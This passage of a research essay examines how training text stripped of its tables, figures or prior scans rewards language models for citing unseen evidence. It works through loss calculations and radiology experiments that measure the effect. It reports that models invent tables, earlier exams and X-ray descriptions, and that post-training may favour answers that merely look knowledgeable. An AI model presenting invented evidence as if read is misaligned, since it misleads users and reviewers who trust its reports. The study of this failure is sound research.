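The labelling model could also mark a long document as missing its data when the document was complete. If a document had more than 30,000 characters, the model received only three extracts of 10,000 characters each, from the beginning, the end and a random point in between. An extract might mention Table 3 while the table itself was in a part the model didn't receive. This error is likely in long documents with numbered tables.

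Errors like these matter more when a fault is rare. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 documents refer to missing data. If the labelling model correctly flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 970, it flags 47 documents. The measured rate would be 4.7% instead of 3%, and most of the flagged documents would be flagged wrongly. These error rates are invented, but a kappa of 0.48 is low enough to allow errors of this size.

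Essential AI extracted the whole dataset with Resiliparse, so a count would also apply only to text extracted that way. Resiliparse tends to garble tables rather than delete them, and Essential AI has a separate label for extraction errors, including badly parsed tables. The small model's kappa for that label was only 0.27 on random documents.

### A rating that overlooks tables

Idahl and colleagues' propella-1 models have rated more than three billion documents for "content integrity", but the rubric doesn't mention tables or figures, so the ratings don't show how often these are lost. The rating is based on whether a document has a proper beginning, middle and end, and whether the text is readable. A document is "mostly complete" if it lacks secondary elements; the rubric's examples are truncated comments, missing sidebar content and a partial author biography. The next grade down, "fragment",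 is for text that has lost its introduction, its conclusion or a substantial part of the middle.

Under Idahl and colleagues' rubric, an article that has lost Table 3 but kept all its paragraphs would probably count as complete or mostly complete. Nemotron-CC is one of the datasets they rated. Its builders used jusText, so most of its tables are presumably gone, yet a labeller following the rubric would have little reason to mark those documents down. Idahl and colleagues chart how often each dataset has integrity problems, but those rates don't measure how often tables are lost.

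One advantage of the ratings over Essential AI's labels is that the propella-1 models can process documents of up to about 64,000 tokens, so they rarely have to rate a document from extracts. A version of the rubric that included a question about tables might work well.

### What range the evidence allows

Without a reliable count, the best option is a rough calculation. For tables on web pages, it needs the share of pages that have a data table (*p*), the share of those pages whose text refers to the table (*r*), and the share of tables lost in processing (*l*). The share of training documents that refer to a lost table is then

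$$M = p \times r \times l$$

Li and colleagues cite the TabLib collection, which took 219 million HTML tables from one 2023 crawl. If that crawl was about as large as the March 2025 crawl, which had 2.74 billion pages, there was one TabLib table for every 12 or 13 pages, and at most 8% of pages had one. Tables tend to cluster on the same pages, so the true share could be as low as 2%.

No one has measured how often the text refers to the table, so the range of 10% to 50% is a guess. Many tables, such as sports standings, need no introduction, while a table in a report almost always gets one. The shares of tables lost by jusText and Trafilatura follow from the comparisons above. The share for Resiliparse is also a guess, based on little more than four pages on which it kept every table.

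| Extraction tool | Share of tables lost | Documents that refer to a lost table, low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| jusText | Nearly all | 0.2% | 4% |
| Trafilatura | About half | 0.1% | 2% |
| Resiliparse | About a tenth | 0.02% | 0.4% |

Even the lowest of these rates would mean almost 5 million documents in a collection the size of Essential-Web. Later filters can also raise the rates. A punctuation rule like C4's would remove most of the tables that Resiliparse keeps. Quality filters could raise or lower the rates, depending on whether they favour pages with tables.

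For web pages, it is harder to estimate how often the text depends on a missing figure, because it is unclear how many articles discuss a chart and how many only have a decorative photograph. A text-only dataset loses nearly all of a figure's content, since it can keep only the caption and alternative text.

The loss is easier to estimate for scientific papers, which made up 13.6% of Olmo 3's training mix. If four in five of them refer to at least one figure, about 11% of the mix comes from documents that refer to a figure missing from the training text. Many of these documents will still have the caption. Before the changes to GROBID, its F1 for recovering figure captions was 0.72 on the biology and medicine papers and 0.86 on the materials science papers. Authors also tend to state a figure's main result in the text, so the share of claims in the training set that lost their support this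 way must be well below 11%.

Estimates from this evidence therefore range from about 2 in 10,000 web documents to roughly a tenth of all training text. The low estimate counts only lost tables and assumes a tool that keeps most of them. The high estimate counts every paper with an unseen figure.

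## What next-token training rewards when the evidence is absent

Pretraining treats a document that has lost its table the same as any other. It scores each of the model's predictions with a loss, which is lower when the model gave more probability to the token that came next.

### The cost of a missing table

Let *C* be the context, meaning the text so far, *E* the missing evidence, and *Y* the claim that the model has to predict. Lower-case letters stand for particular values, so *e* is one table that might have been on the page and *y* is one figure the author might have given. If the model can't see the table, its average loss is lowest when it gives each figure the probability

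$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_{e} p(e \mid c)\, p(y \mid c, e)$$

Here $p(e \mid c)$ is the share of contexts like this one that came with table *e*, and $p(y \mid c, e)$ is the probability that an author looking at that table would write *y*. The formula averages what authors would have written over every table they might have had, weighted by how common each table is in such contexts. A model only has to learn how often each figure follows such a context, without computing the average explicitly.

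Suppose the sentence is "Table 3 shows that deaths fell by __%", and that in similar documents the figure is 10 in half of cases, 20 in 30% and 30 in 20%. If the model gave the right figure a probability of *p*, its loss in bits is $\log_2(1/p)$, so a probability of a half costs 1 bit and a quarter costs 2. Without the table, the lowest average loss that any model can reach is the entropy of the figure, written *H*:

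$$H(Y \mid C) = 0.5 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.5} + 0.3 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.3} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.2} \approx 1.49$$

If the table comes earlier in the text, a model that can read it knows the figure for certain and the loss is zero. The difference between the two losses is the conditional mutual information, the amount that the evidence adds to what the context already gave away:

$$I(Y; E \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, E) = 1.49 - 0 = 1.49$$

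This quantity is close to zero if the prose has already given the figure, and small in practice if the model remembers the study from another document. If only the table gives the figure, further training on the same kind of text can't reduce the loss below 1.49 bits.

A model that has reached this minimum still writes many wrong figures. If it samples a figure from its probabilities, and the real figures have the same frequencies, it is right with probability $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$ and wrong 62% of the time. It could write fewer wrong figures by writing that it has no table, but this would raise its training loss.

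| Probabilities the model gives | Average loss (bits) | Sentences with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to "10", 30% to "20", 20% to "30" | 1.49 | 62% |
| 98% to "10", 1% to each of the others | 3.34 | About half |
| 20% to "the table is missing", the rest shared as in the top row | 1.81 | About half |
| 50% to "the table is missing", the rest shared as in the top row | 2.49 | 31% |

On documents whose tables are missing, the model with the lowest loss writes the most wrong figures. The author had the table, so "The table is missing" never comes next, and giving those words probability *r* raises the model's loss by $\log_2(1/(1-r))$ bits each time. People do complain on the web, mostly in comments and forums, that a link is dead or an image won't load, so a model can learn how to make such a complaint, but these documents train it not to make one when a table is missing.

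### The same calculation for images

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mathematics to explain mirages, in which a model confidently describes an input, such as an image, that nobody gave it. The paper's models take a question *Q* and an image *V* and produce an answer *A*.

Their Proposition 1 compares the best model that uses the image with the best model that ignores it. The difference in average loss is exactly $I(A; V \mid Q)$, the counterpart of the 1.49 bits for the table. If the answer to questions about the colour of a banana in a photograph is "yellow" 95% of the time and "green" otherwise, a model that ignores the photograph loses only 0.29 bits per question. When the difference is this small, a low training loss is poor evidence that a model uses images.

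How small it is depends on the subject. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues tested, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, seeing the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. They also note that the proposition shows only that the loss can't rule out a model that ignores images, not that training will produce one.

Proposition 2 is about questions with no image. Every training example includes an image that fits its question, so the loss doesn't depend at all on what the model does without one. Two models could have identical losses even if one declines such questions and the other invents a picture. The proposition then supposes that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images it would expect:

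$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that there is no image, and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the probability of image *v* given question *q* in the training data. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the model answers as if it had seen that kind. Since people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, the model will often answer as if it had seen something noteworthy, such as a disease. This is plausible, but the averaging is an assumption that the proof doesn't establish.

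The training set includes web documents whose tables were lost, so training scores the model on predicting their text without the evidence. The best score comes only from averaging the next-token probabilities over what the missing table could have contained. Unlike an image model that invents a picture in a situation its training never covered, a language model that completes "deaths fell by" without a table is doing what its training rewarded.

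That strengthens the case for text, but only when the model is continuing a document. When a user asks an assistant about a report but forgets to attach it, the situation is different, and the model's behaviour again depends on how it generalises.

### Copying an author who saw more

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents have long dealt with a version of this problem. In behaviour cloning, a model learns to act by predicting what an expert did next. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that ordinary next-token training is behaviour cloning with words as the actions. The experts are the people who wrote the training text, and they often had information that the model lacks.

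According to the Alignment Forum post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a model that imitates a better-informed expert will "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened." Sampling from the averaged probabilities is equivalent to picking a possible value for the hidden information at random and then acting as if one had observed it. In the example, the model in effect makes up a Table 3, with a 30% chance that it shows 20, and reports the result as if it had read the real table.

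This can happen even when nothing is missing from the page because, according to the post, a gap in ability has the same effect as a gap in information. If the table shows deaths falling from 1,250 to 1,000 and the author writes "20%", a model that can't do the division is no better at predicting that figure than one without the table.

A learner can sometimes imitate an expert well despite lacking information the expert has. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) summarises earlier "no-go" results, which apply when a hidden feature influences the expert's actions but isn't reflected in anything else the learner observes. The paper then shows that a learner that practises in its environment can perform nearly as well as the expert if its observations eventually reveal the hidden feature. A robot, for example, can often discover missing information by trying things.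 Pretraining offers no such practice, and a model can't recover the figures in a lost table from the page unless the prose repeats them.

Another problem arises once the model's own guess becomes part of its context. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always has the prize.

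Now the model has to choose a box itself. Having no better information, it picks one at random, then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is 50%. The expert's choice of box 1 was excellent evidence that the prize was there, and the model treats its own random choice as the same kind of evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

Statisticians distinguish between observing that something happened and making it happen, and write the latter as "do". Applied to the missing table, the distinction is

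$$p(e \mid c, y) \neq p(e \mid c, \mathrm{do}(y)) = p(e \mid c)$$

If a human author who has seen the table writes "20%", the table almost certainly shows 20. If the model writes "20%" after a random draw, the chance that the table shows 20 is still 30%. But the model has learned to continue text by people who had seen the table, so its next sentences will fit a table that shows 20. They might explain, for example, why the fall was twice as large as in a neighbouring region.

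Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the training data knew which machine was best and chose it in 60% of rounds, and each of the others in 10%. They show three runs in which the imitator treated its own choices as evidence. In two of them, it settled on a bad machine. In one run, it chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times.

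The imitator kept choosing machine 3 after losing because it treated its own choices as evidence of which machine was best. An expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best machine as if another one is, so each choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is best by six. A loss should divide those odds by three, so choosing machine 3 and losing still doubles them. In the three runs where the imitator treated its choices as interventions instead, it mostly chose the best machine by the end.

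Ortega and colleagues expect this to have little effect on language models if the context already reveals most of what the author knew, and a large effect if the context is ambiguous and the model can't look anything up. They also consider models whose output goes back onto the web and into later training sets, where it would reinforce the original errors. A page that a model wrote about a Table 3 that never existed would be one more document with missing evidence.

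Their remedy is to let the model act and then ask the expert what they would have done at that point. This isn't possible with a fixed collection of web pages, because nobody can ask the writers how they would have continued after the model's wrong figure. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion about larger models, since even a perfect predictor would have the same fault. In its example, somebody asks a language model about a research paper and the model guesses that the author is Maxwell. Because the name is now in its context, the model may go on to write as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

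### Three things one sentence can teach

Training on the sentence "As Table 3 shows, deaths fell by 20%" can teach a model to use phrases that refer to evidence, to guess what a table contains, and to sound certain. Missing evidence affects each of these differently.

The phrase "As Table 3 shows" is just as common in documents that have their tables, so a model would learn it anyway. Training on documents that have lost their tables teaches the model to use the phrase where there is no table. A model that matched its training text perfectly would do this about as often as the training text does. If jusText had extracted that text, the earlier rough estimate implies that 0.2% to 4% of the web pages the model wrote would refer to a nonexistent table. This rate is low, but it would be much higher for research reports, because real reports refer to tables so often.

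The guess may be reasonable. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. In models that had only been through pretraining, this confidence was usually well calibrated, so that answers with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time, except when the models reasoned step by step before answering. A pretrained model's uncertainty about Table 3 would thus show up in the spread of its answers to a hundred repeated queries, but a reader who asks once sees only "20%".

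Models would still guess sometimes even if every document kept its evidence. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that good text predictors will invent certain arbitrary facts even under ideal conditions.

Missing evidence has its clearest effect on tone. An author looking at a table has little reason to hedge. If 5% of such authors write "roughly" or "may have", a model that copies them will also hedge 5% of the time, even though 62% of its figures are wrong. Its hedging reflects how certain the authors were, not its own chance of being right. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* similarly argues that a cloned model asks for help as often as the expert did, however much of the expert's knowledge it lacks.

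A model can also learn some of these behaviors without the others. If it has memorized the study, it may give the right figure and still cite a table that isn't there, which a test that only counts wrong figures would miss. If the developer has removed every table reference from the training text, the model may guess just as confidently but cite nothing.

### Whether the reward produces a habit

The calculations so far show only what lowers the loss on documents with missing evidence. There are several reasons to doubt that a model will therefore invoke unseen evidence in general.

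Most authors saw their evidence. If the table really showed a 20% fall, training on the sentence without the table teaches the model something true. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of learning in *How do language models learn facts?*, using small models trained on biographies of invented people. Each biography stated six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer, and no fact could be worked out from the others. In that respect the biographies resemble claims whose evidence is missing.

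The models first learned how common each answer was overall, which is the averaging in the formula above. Their performance then plateaued, and the plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. Eventually they learned the facts about individuals and could supply them in biographies with new wording. So a model can learn true facts from unsupported statements, probably after seeing several texts about the same person.

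But as the models learned the real facts, they also began to make overconfident, wrong predictions about people they had never encountered. They were less confident about these people than about people from the training data, but still far too confident. The objection therefore holds for claims that the training data repeats often enough, but not when a model writes about a study it has barely seen or a table that a user forgot to include. The models were also very small, and none of their training text showed what to write when a fact is unknown.

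Another objection is that many documents keep their tables, and a model can learn from these that claims depend on evidence. A model can usually detect whether its context contains a table. The best strategy for a mixed training set is to read the table when there is one and guess when there isn't, so documents with lost tables needn't undo what the model learns from intact ones. But the reward for learning to read tables shrinks as more of them are lost. If 40% are lost, it saves an average of 0.89 bits per sentence instead of 1.49, which is still a lot. If nearly all are lost, it saves almost nothing.

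*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* argues that a model trained on documents with missing context may ignore the context even when it is there. Its example is a program cut in two, so that one part uses a component but lacks the line that imports it. A model trained on that part may later use the component in a program that imports a different one.

The paper supports this with a simple mathematical example. The first item in a sequence is a 0 or a 1, and each later item independently copies it with a fixed probability, say 90%. A model trained only on sequences without their first item will treat that item, when it is supplied, as another unreliable copy. It gives the next item an 82% chance of matching the first when the true chance is 90%, and its average loss is 0.51 bits instead of 0.47. Even unlimited training data of this kind doesn't correct the error. However, real training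 sets contain many complete documents, while the model in this example never trained on a complete sequence, so the result is most worrying for kinds of evidence that a pipeline removes almost everywhere.

More fundamentally, intact documents can't teach a model what to do when the evidence is absent, because they never include that situation. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned an image model only on questions with the correct image, the model went from producing mirages for 45% of blank or wrong images to 96%.

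The order of a document also matters. On the imaginary page about evening walks, Table 1 comes after the sentence that refers to it, so even if the pipeline had kept the table, the model would have had to predict "60" before seeing it. Seeing "60" would then have made the table easier to predict, by exactly as many bits as seeing the table first would have saved on "60". Many intact documents therefore reward the same unsupported claim, but they also teach the model that a table should follow and agree with the claim, and in its own writing the model would invent that table too.

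The remaining objection is that a model can learn how articles are written without writing that way when it answers questions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a model can learn to write "As Table 3 shows" when simulating a report writer and still, as the assistant, point out that the user forgot to attach the table.

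This is probably the best reason to doubt that the habit carries over, but people often ask assistants to write reports, and when they do, they want the report writer's voice. Post-training might also reward the wrong responses. A shorter account of Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes post-training as promoting responses in which the assistant is knowledgeable and helpful. To a rater who doesn't check, a response that cites a precise figure from Table 3 looks more knowledgeable than one that admits there is no table.

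*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* argues that reinforcement learning should encourage calibration, because overconfidence reduces reward. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning systematically breaks the calibration from pretraining. The table example suggests one way this could happen. If a model earns a point for the right figure and nothing for any other response, its best policy is to write "10" every time. This raises its accuracy from 38% to 50%. But its answers no longer vary, so asking repeatedly no longer reveals its uncertainty.

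Training a model on the results of its own attempts can correct false predictions it learned from expert records. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The other five changed, and only the experts knew their settings. The experts never made a mistake, so the model learned that the lock opens once the last switches are set, and it predicted success even after setting them at random. The team then trained it on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. It opened the lock 17% of the time, compared with 16% before, but a measure of its false prediction of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

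The model had learned to stop predicting success but had not become much better at guessing. In that game, though, the padlock reveals every wrong guess, whereas a person rating a model's report has to notice that there is no Table 3.

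## Experiments that trained models on text without its evidence

Several research groups have trained models on text whose evidence was missing, then trained again after changing the text or supplying the evidence. Most wanted to fix a fault in a particular product, and only one experiment involved pretraining on web pages. The clearest results come from experiments with chest X-rays.

### X-ray reports that mention earlier scans

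Radiologists usually compare a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, so their reports often contain phrases like "unchanged from the prior radiograph". Researchers who train models to write these reports have often supplied only the current scan, so the reports cite evidence, the earlier scan, that is missing from the training data.

Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model called RadTex on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays with their reports. Of the reports RadTex wrote, 43.0% referred to earlier exams it had never received. The researchers then deleted every sentence containing "prior" or "compar" from the training reports and retrained the model. These references fell by 99.8%, to fewer than one report in a thousand. A score for how well the diagnoses in the model's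 reports matched those in the real ones also fell, by 4.0%.

The two models had the same design and learned from the same scans, so the deleted sentences are the likely cause of the difference. The deletions didn't make the model worse at reading scans. In a separate test, a classifier built on the model's image features did slightly better when the training reports had no references to earlier exams (79.3 against 78.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect).

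The 99.8% figure overstates the result, though, because the same word-matching program chose the sentences to delete and counted the references afterwards. A model that has rarely seen the word "prior" will rarely write it, but it can still refer to an earlier scan in other words. A sample report from the model trained on the cleaned text describes part of the chest as "stable in appearance", which no one can tell from a single scan, and mentions a "residual" build-up of fluid.

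Words that suggest a comparison with an earlier scan are common in the data used to train models to write radiology reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 such keywords and found at least one in 76.3% of reports. "Prior" appeared in 25% of them, "unchanged" in 29% and "stable" in 19%. The 76.3% figure is somewhat too high, because "change" can also describe a single scan, as in "degenerative changes in the spine".

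Ramesh and colleagues tried two ways of editing the reports. In the first, a small model picked out sentences that referred to earlier exams, and GPT-3 rewrote them. In the second, a small model deleted the individual words that referred to earlier exams. The second method cost less and came closer to edits made by hand, but it left some broken sentences, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." They used it on the whole collection, and the number of keywords fell by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074.

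That 68% describes the training data, and Ramesh and colleagues show only by example that the retrained model made fewer references to earlier exams. Their model also assembles its reports from existing reports or sentences instead of writing new ones, so it cannot use a phrase that has been removed from them. Its scores for clinical content rose by a few percent, but medical annotators had removed references to earlier exams from the test reports. A model that makes fewer such references should score higher on those reports even if it reads scans no better.

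### Supplying the earlier scans

RadTex may have invented earlier exams because its training reports described exams it wasn't given, or because those reports often used phrases that refer to earlier exams. Deleting sentences can't distinguish between these explanations. If frequency were the whole explanation, supplying the earlier exams and leaving the phrases in place would make no difference.

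In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, to write the same kinds of report. One copy received a single scan. The other also received other views of the chest, the reason for the scan, the technique used, and any earlier scans and reports in the patient's records. They then tested both copies without the extra material and searched the output for 33 words and phrases such as "new", "stable" and "worsened".

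| Part of the report | Reports tested | Trained on one scan | Trained with clinical context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, a detailed description of the scan | 2,668 | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression, a short conclusion | 3,955 | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The last two columns give the share of reports with at least one of these words. The copy trained with context used them about half as often in its findings and two-fifths less often in its impressions. When tested without the context, it was about as accurate at diagnosis as the other copy, slightly better on some test sets and slightly worse on one.

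This experiment tests the effect of missing evidence better than RadTex did, because the comparisons stayed in the training reports. The second copy could learn that radiologists compare scans when an earlier one is available. It saw examples of both situations, since its training data also included patients with no earlier scans on file, whose prompts didn't ask for a comparison.

Kang and colleagues added several kinds of context at once, so the earlier scans may not account for all of the improvement. Some of the 33 words can also describe a single scan, as "increased" does in "increased markings", which may explain part of the 10.7% and 25.8% that remained. Other cases may remain because the model received at most the two most recent earlier studies, while a radiologist may have looked at others.

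### Correcting the habit after training

Developers can also keep the original training unchanged and correct the model afterward. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started with a model trained in the usual way on MIMIC-CXR to write reports. They chose about 20,000 training reports that contained the string "compar" and had GPT-4 remove the references to earlier exams. For example, it changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present". It also deleted lines that had no information about the current scan.

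They used the edited reports in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to predict them. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trained it on pairs, with the edited report as the better answer and the original as the worse one. The loss for each pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

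Here *x* is the scan and any background information, $y_w$ is the edited report and $y_l$ is the original. The model now gives a report with probability $\pi$, and gave it with probability $\pi_0$ before this training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the probability of the edited report rises relative to that of the original.

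The table compares the models' reports with the reports used to train them. The figures for the training reports are the team's line counts divided by its 19,806 reports.

| Text | Lines per report that refer to an earlier exam |
|---|---|
| Selected training reports, before editing | 2.95 |
| The same reports, after editing by GPT-4 | 1.17 |
| Model before correction | 1.34 |
| Model after ordinary fine-tuning on the edited reports | 1.28 |
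| Model after DPO, three versions | 0.28 to 0.42 |

DPO reduced references to earlier exams by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while ordinary fine-tuning barely changed them. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't stop a model from inventing earlier exams, but their counts suggest that the fine-tuned model simply learned to roughly match its training text, which is what next-token training rewards. They had deliberately chosen reports that made comparisons, and GPT-4 missed about 40% of the references, so the edited reports still averaged 1.17 lines referring to earlier exams, compared with 1.28 in the fine-tuned model's reports. The result doesn't show what would happen with thoroughly cleaned reports.

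DPO probably worked better because it depends on the differences between two reports. References that GPT-4 missed appear in both reports and largely cancel out, while those it removed appear only in the worse report, so the loss always pushes the model away from them.

After DPO, 21% to 27% of reports still mentioned an earlier exam, compared with 52% before. The version with the fewest such mentions also seemed to make more clinical mistakes. When a radiologist or trainee checked its reports on 33 scans, 85% had a major error, compared with 64% for the original model. The other two versions did about as well as the original, or slightly worse.

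Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, argue that a model trained on reports with the comparisons removed loses the ability to make them, even when a doctor supplies an earlier scan. Instead of retraining the model, they adjust its internal activations as it writes, pushing them away from a direction associated with comparisons. A developer can switch the adjustment off when there is an earlier scan. On MIMIC-CXR, it lowered their score for invented comparisons by a fifth, from 0.237 to 0.189, a much smaller reduction than DPO achieved.

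### A model trained on questions about missing images

The X-ray models received the current scan, but Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images altogether. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, using only the text of 100,000 multiple-choice questions and answers about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark. A question might ask whether a scan shows a certain condition or where the condition appears.

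On a held-out test, this "super-guesser" beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison, although those models can process images. It also beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It explained its answers by describing what the X-rays showed, and Asadi and colleagues considered some of these explanations indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

The model had no access to the X-rays, so its accuracy must come from the wording of the questions, general medical knowledge and patterns in how the benchmark's builders wrote the answers. Fine-tuning on 100,000 questions from the same benchmark is a good way to learn those patterns. The model's score is therefore mainly evidence of a weakness in the benchmark, not evidence that X-rays are unnecessary.

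The model's explanations are more relevant to missing evidence than its score. Training on examples written by people or programs with access to the scans was enough to teach the model to describe scans it had never received, and nothing in the training penalised these descriptions. Because many of its answers were right, it would have earned credit on a test that marked only the answers.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this behaviour came from removing the images. Asadi and colleagues don't describe a second model trained on the same questions with the images included, and a text-only model might have described absent X-rays even before the fine-tuning. Leading commercial models, which were trained on many images, also describe images that nobody gave them. The team says that explaining the effect will require controlled training experiments.

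### Descriptions that go beyond their tables

Researchers ran into a similar problem years earlier, when they trained models to turn tables into sentences. WikiBio, a popular dataset for this task, pairs tables of facts about people with short descriptions of them. The pairing was automatic, and nobody checked that each table supported its description.

Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, found that 62% of the descriptions contained information that wasn't in the table. In their example, the table lists Michael Dahlquist as a drummer born in Seattle, and the description adds that he played in the band Silkworm. A model that learns to write this description from the table is like one that learns to write "20%" without Table 3. It can learn that drummers' biographies usually name a band, but it can't work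 out which band from the table.

BLEU, the usual measure for scoring these models, made the problem worse. It counts the short runs of words that a model's sentence shares with the reference description. Dhingra and colleagues compared three possible sentences about Dahlquist.

| What the sentence adds to his name and dates | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| He was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead (false) | 0.79 | 0.76 |
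| He was a drummer | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| He was a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false sentence first because "in the" and "band" also appear in the reference. A developer who used BLEU to choose between models could therefore pick the one that invents bands. Dhingra and colleagues' measure, PARENT, also checks the words against the table. It gives credit for correct facts that the reference leaves out, and it doesn't penalise a model for omitting facts that are in the reference but not in the table.

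The best models in this experiment probably added less unsupported material than their training text contains. The team asked people to choose between pairs of sentences and told them to count any information missing from the table as a fault, even if it was true. The raters preferred sentences from the best family of models, which scored 0.40 on average, to the real descriptions, which scored 0.20. They also judged how natural and informative the sentences were, so the scores don't measure unsupported claims alone. Two simpler neural models scored well below the real descriptions.

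The X-ray reports support the same conclusion. The real reports in the test set of Banerjee and colleagues average 3.4 lines that refer to an earlier exam, while their model's reports averaged 1.34 before any correction. Part of the gap may come from the model writing shorter reports. Still, neither case suggests that models show this habit more often than their training text does, though a model can do a lot of harm just by matching that text.

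### Documents cut during pretraining

All the models so far had one narrow task. The closest known test in general pretraining is *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, which compared models trained on documents cut at arbitrary points with models trained on whole documents. Both sets of models used the same collections of text, and best-fit packing kept the second set's documents whole wherever possible.

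The result for computer code is the most relevant. When a cut separates a name's definition from the lines that use it, the name is left undefined, like a reference to Table 3 in a text that is missing the table. An analysis program can find every such name, so nobody has to judge whether a reference is supported.

The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens of code each, one on whole documents and one on cut documents, and had them write programs for two standard sets of problems. Cutting the documents roughly doubled the share of programs that used at least one undefined name, from 2.4% to 5.1% on one set and from 4.0% to 9.5% on the other.

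The experiments with web text used 13-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Test | Cut, 2,048 tokens | Whole, 2,048 tokens | Cut, 8,192 tokens | Whole, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from a passage whose facts had been altered | 45.6 | 51.0 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| Keeping a news summary faithful to the article | 32.8 | 39.6 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
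| Common sense and general knowledge, with no passage | 64.4 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 64.1 |

In the first test, the passage contradicts what the model has probably learned elsewhere, so the model must use the passage to score well. Training on whole documents improved scores there but made little difference when there was no passage to use. This supports the paper's argument that training with missing context makes a model rely less on context even when it is available. The results for summaries are less consistent. The gain at 8,192 tokens wasn't statistically significant on this measure, and on a second set of articles the shorter-sequence model did no better when trained on whole documents.

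These figures also give a rough idea of how common the fault has to be to have an effect. The web dataset had about a billion documents, which filled about 260 million sequences of 2,048 tokens when joined end to end. Each boundary between sequences can cut at most one document, so at most about a quarter of the documents were cut. With the longer sequences there were 65 million boundaries, so at most 6.5% of documents were cut. The gain on the altered passages was still 2.9 points, down from 5.4.

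So a fault that affects a few percent of documents can measurably change a large model. This share is higher than the 0.02% to 4% of web documents estimated earlier to refer to a lost table. A cut is also more damaging than a lost table because it removes all the text before it, but that text is still in the training set, while a lost table may not be.

*Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing* (2025) later studied the same problem in models that receive further pretraining on new text. Its method overlaps neighbouring sequences so that a passage after a cut keeps some of its context. The paper reports fewer hallucinations caused by cutting, but bases this on a case study.

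### How far the results carry over to web pretraining

The X-ray studies may still apply to web text, even though about three-quarters of their training reports contained comparison words and only a small share of web pages refer to a lost table. A language model adapts to the kind of document it is writing, so the fault's frequency within that kind of document matters more than its frequency overall. If a training set of 10,000 documents includes 100 reports of medical trials, and 60 of those refer to a table that extraction removed, only 0.6% of the whole set has this fault, but the relevant rate when somebody asks the model for a trial report is 60%.

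The rate of missing evidence within each kind of document therefore matters more than the overall rate. Scientific papers are probably most like the X-ray reports, because text-only training sets omit nearly all of their figures. A sports page missing its league table may have little effect on how a model writes about medicine. No study has compared these rates across kinds of document and then checked whether a model's writing follows them.

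A general model also has more chances to learn when a reference is appropriate. RadTex never received an earlier scan, so it couldn't learn that comparisons depend on one, but web training sets include many pages with their tables intact. The experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that such examples help a lot. Their model made far fewer comparisons, though still some, after training on a mixture of patients with and without earlier scans.

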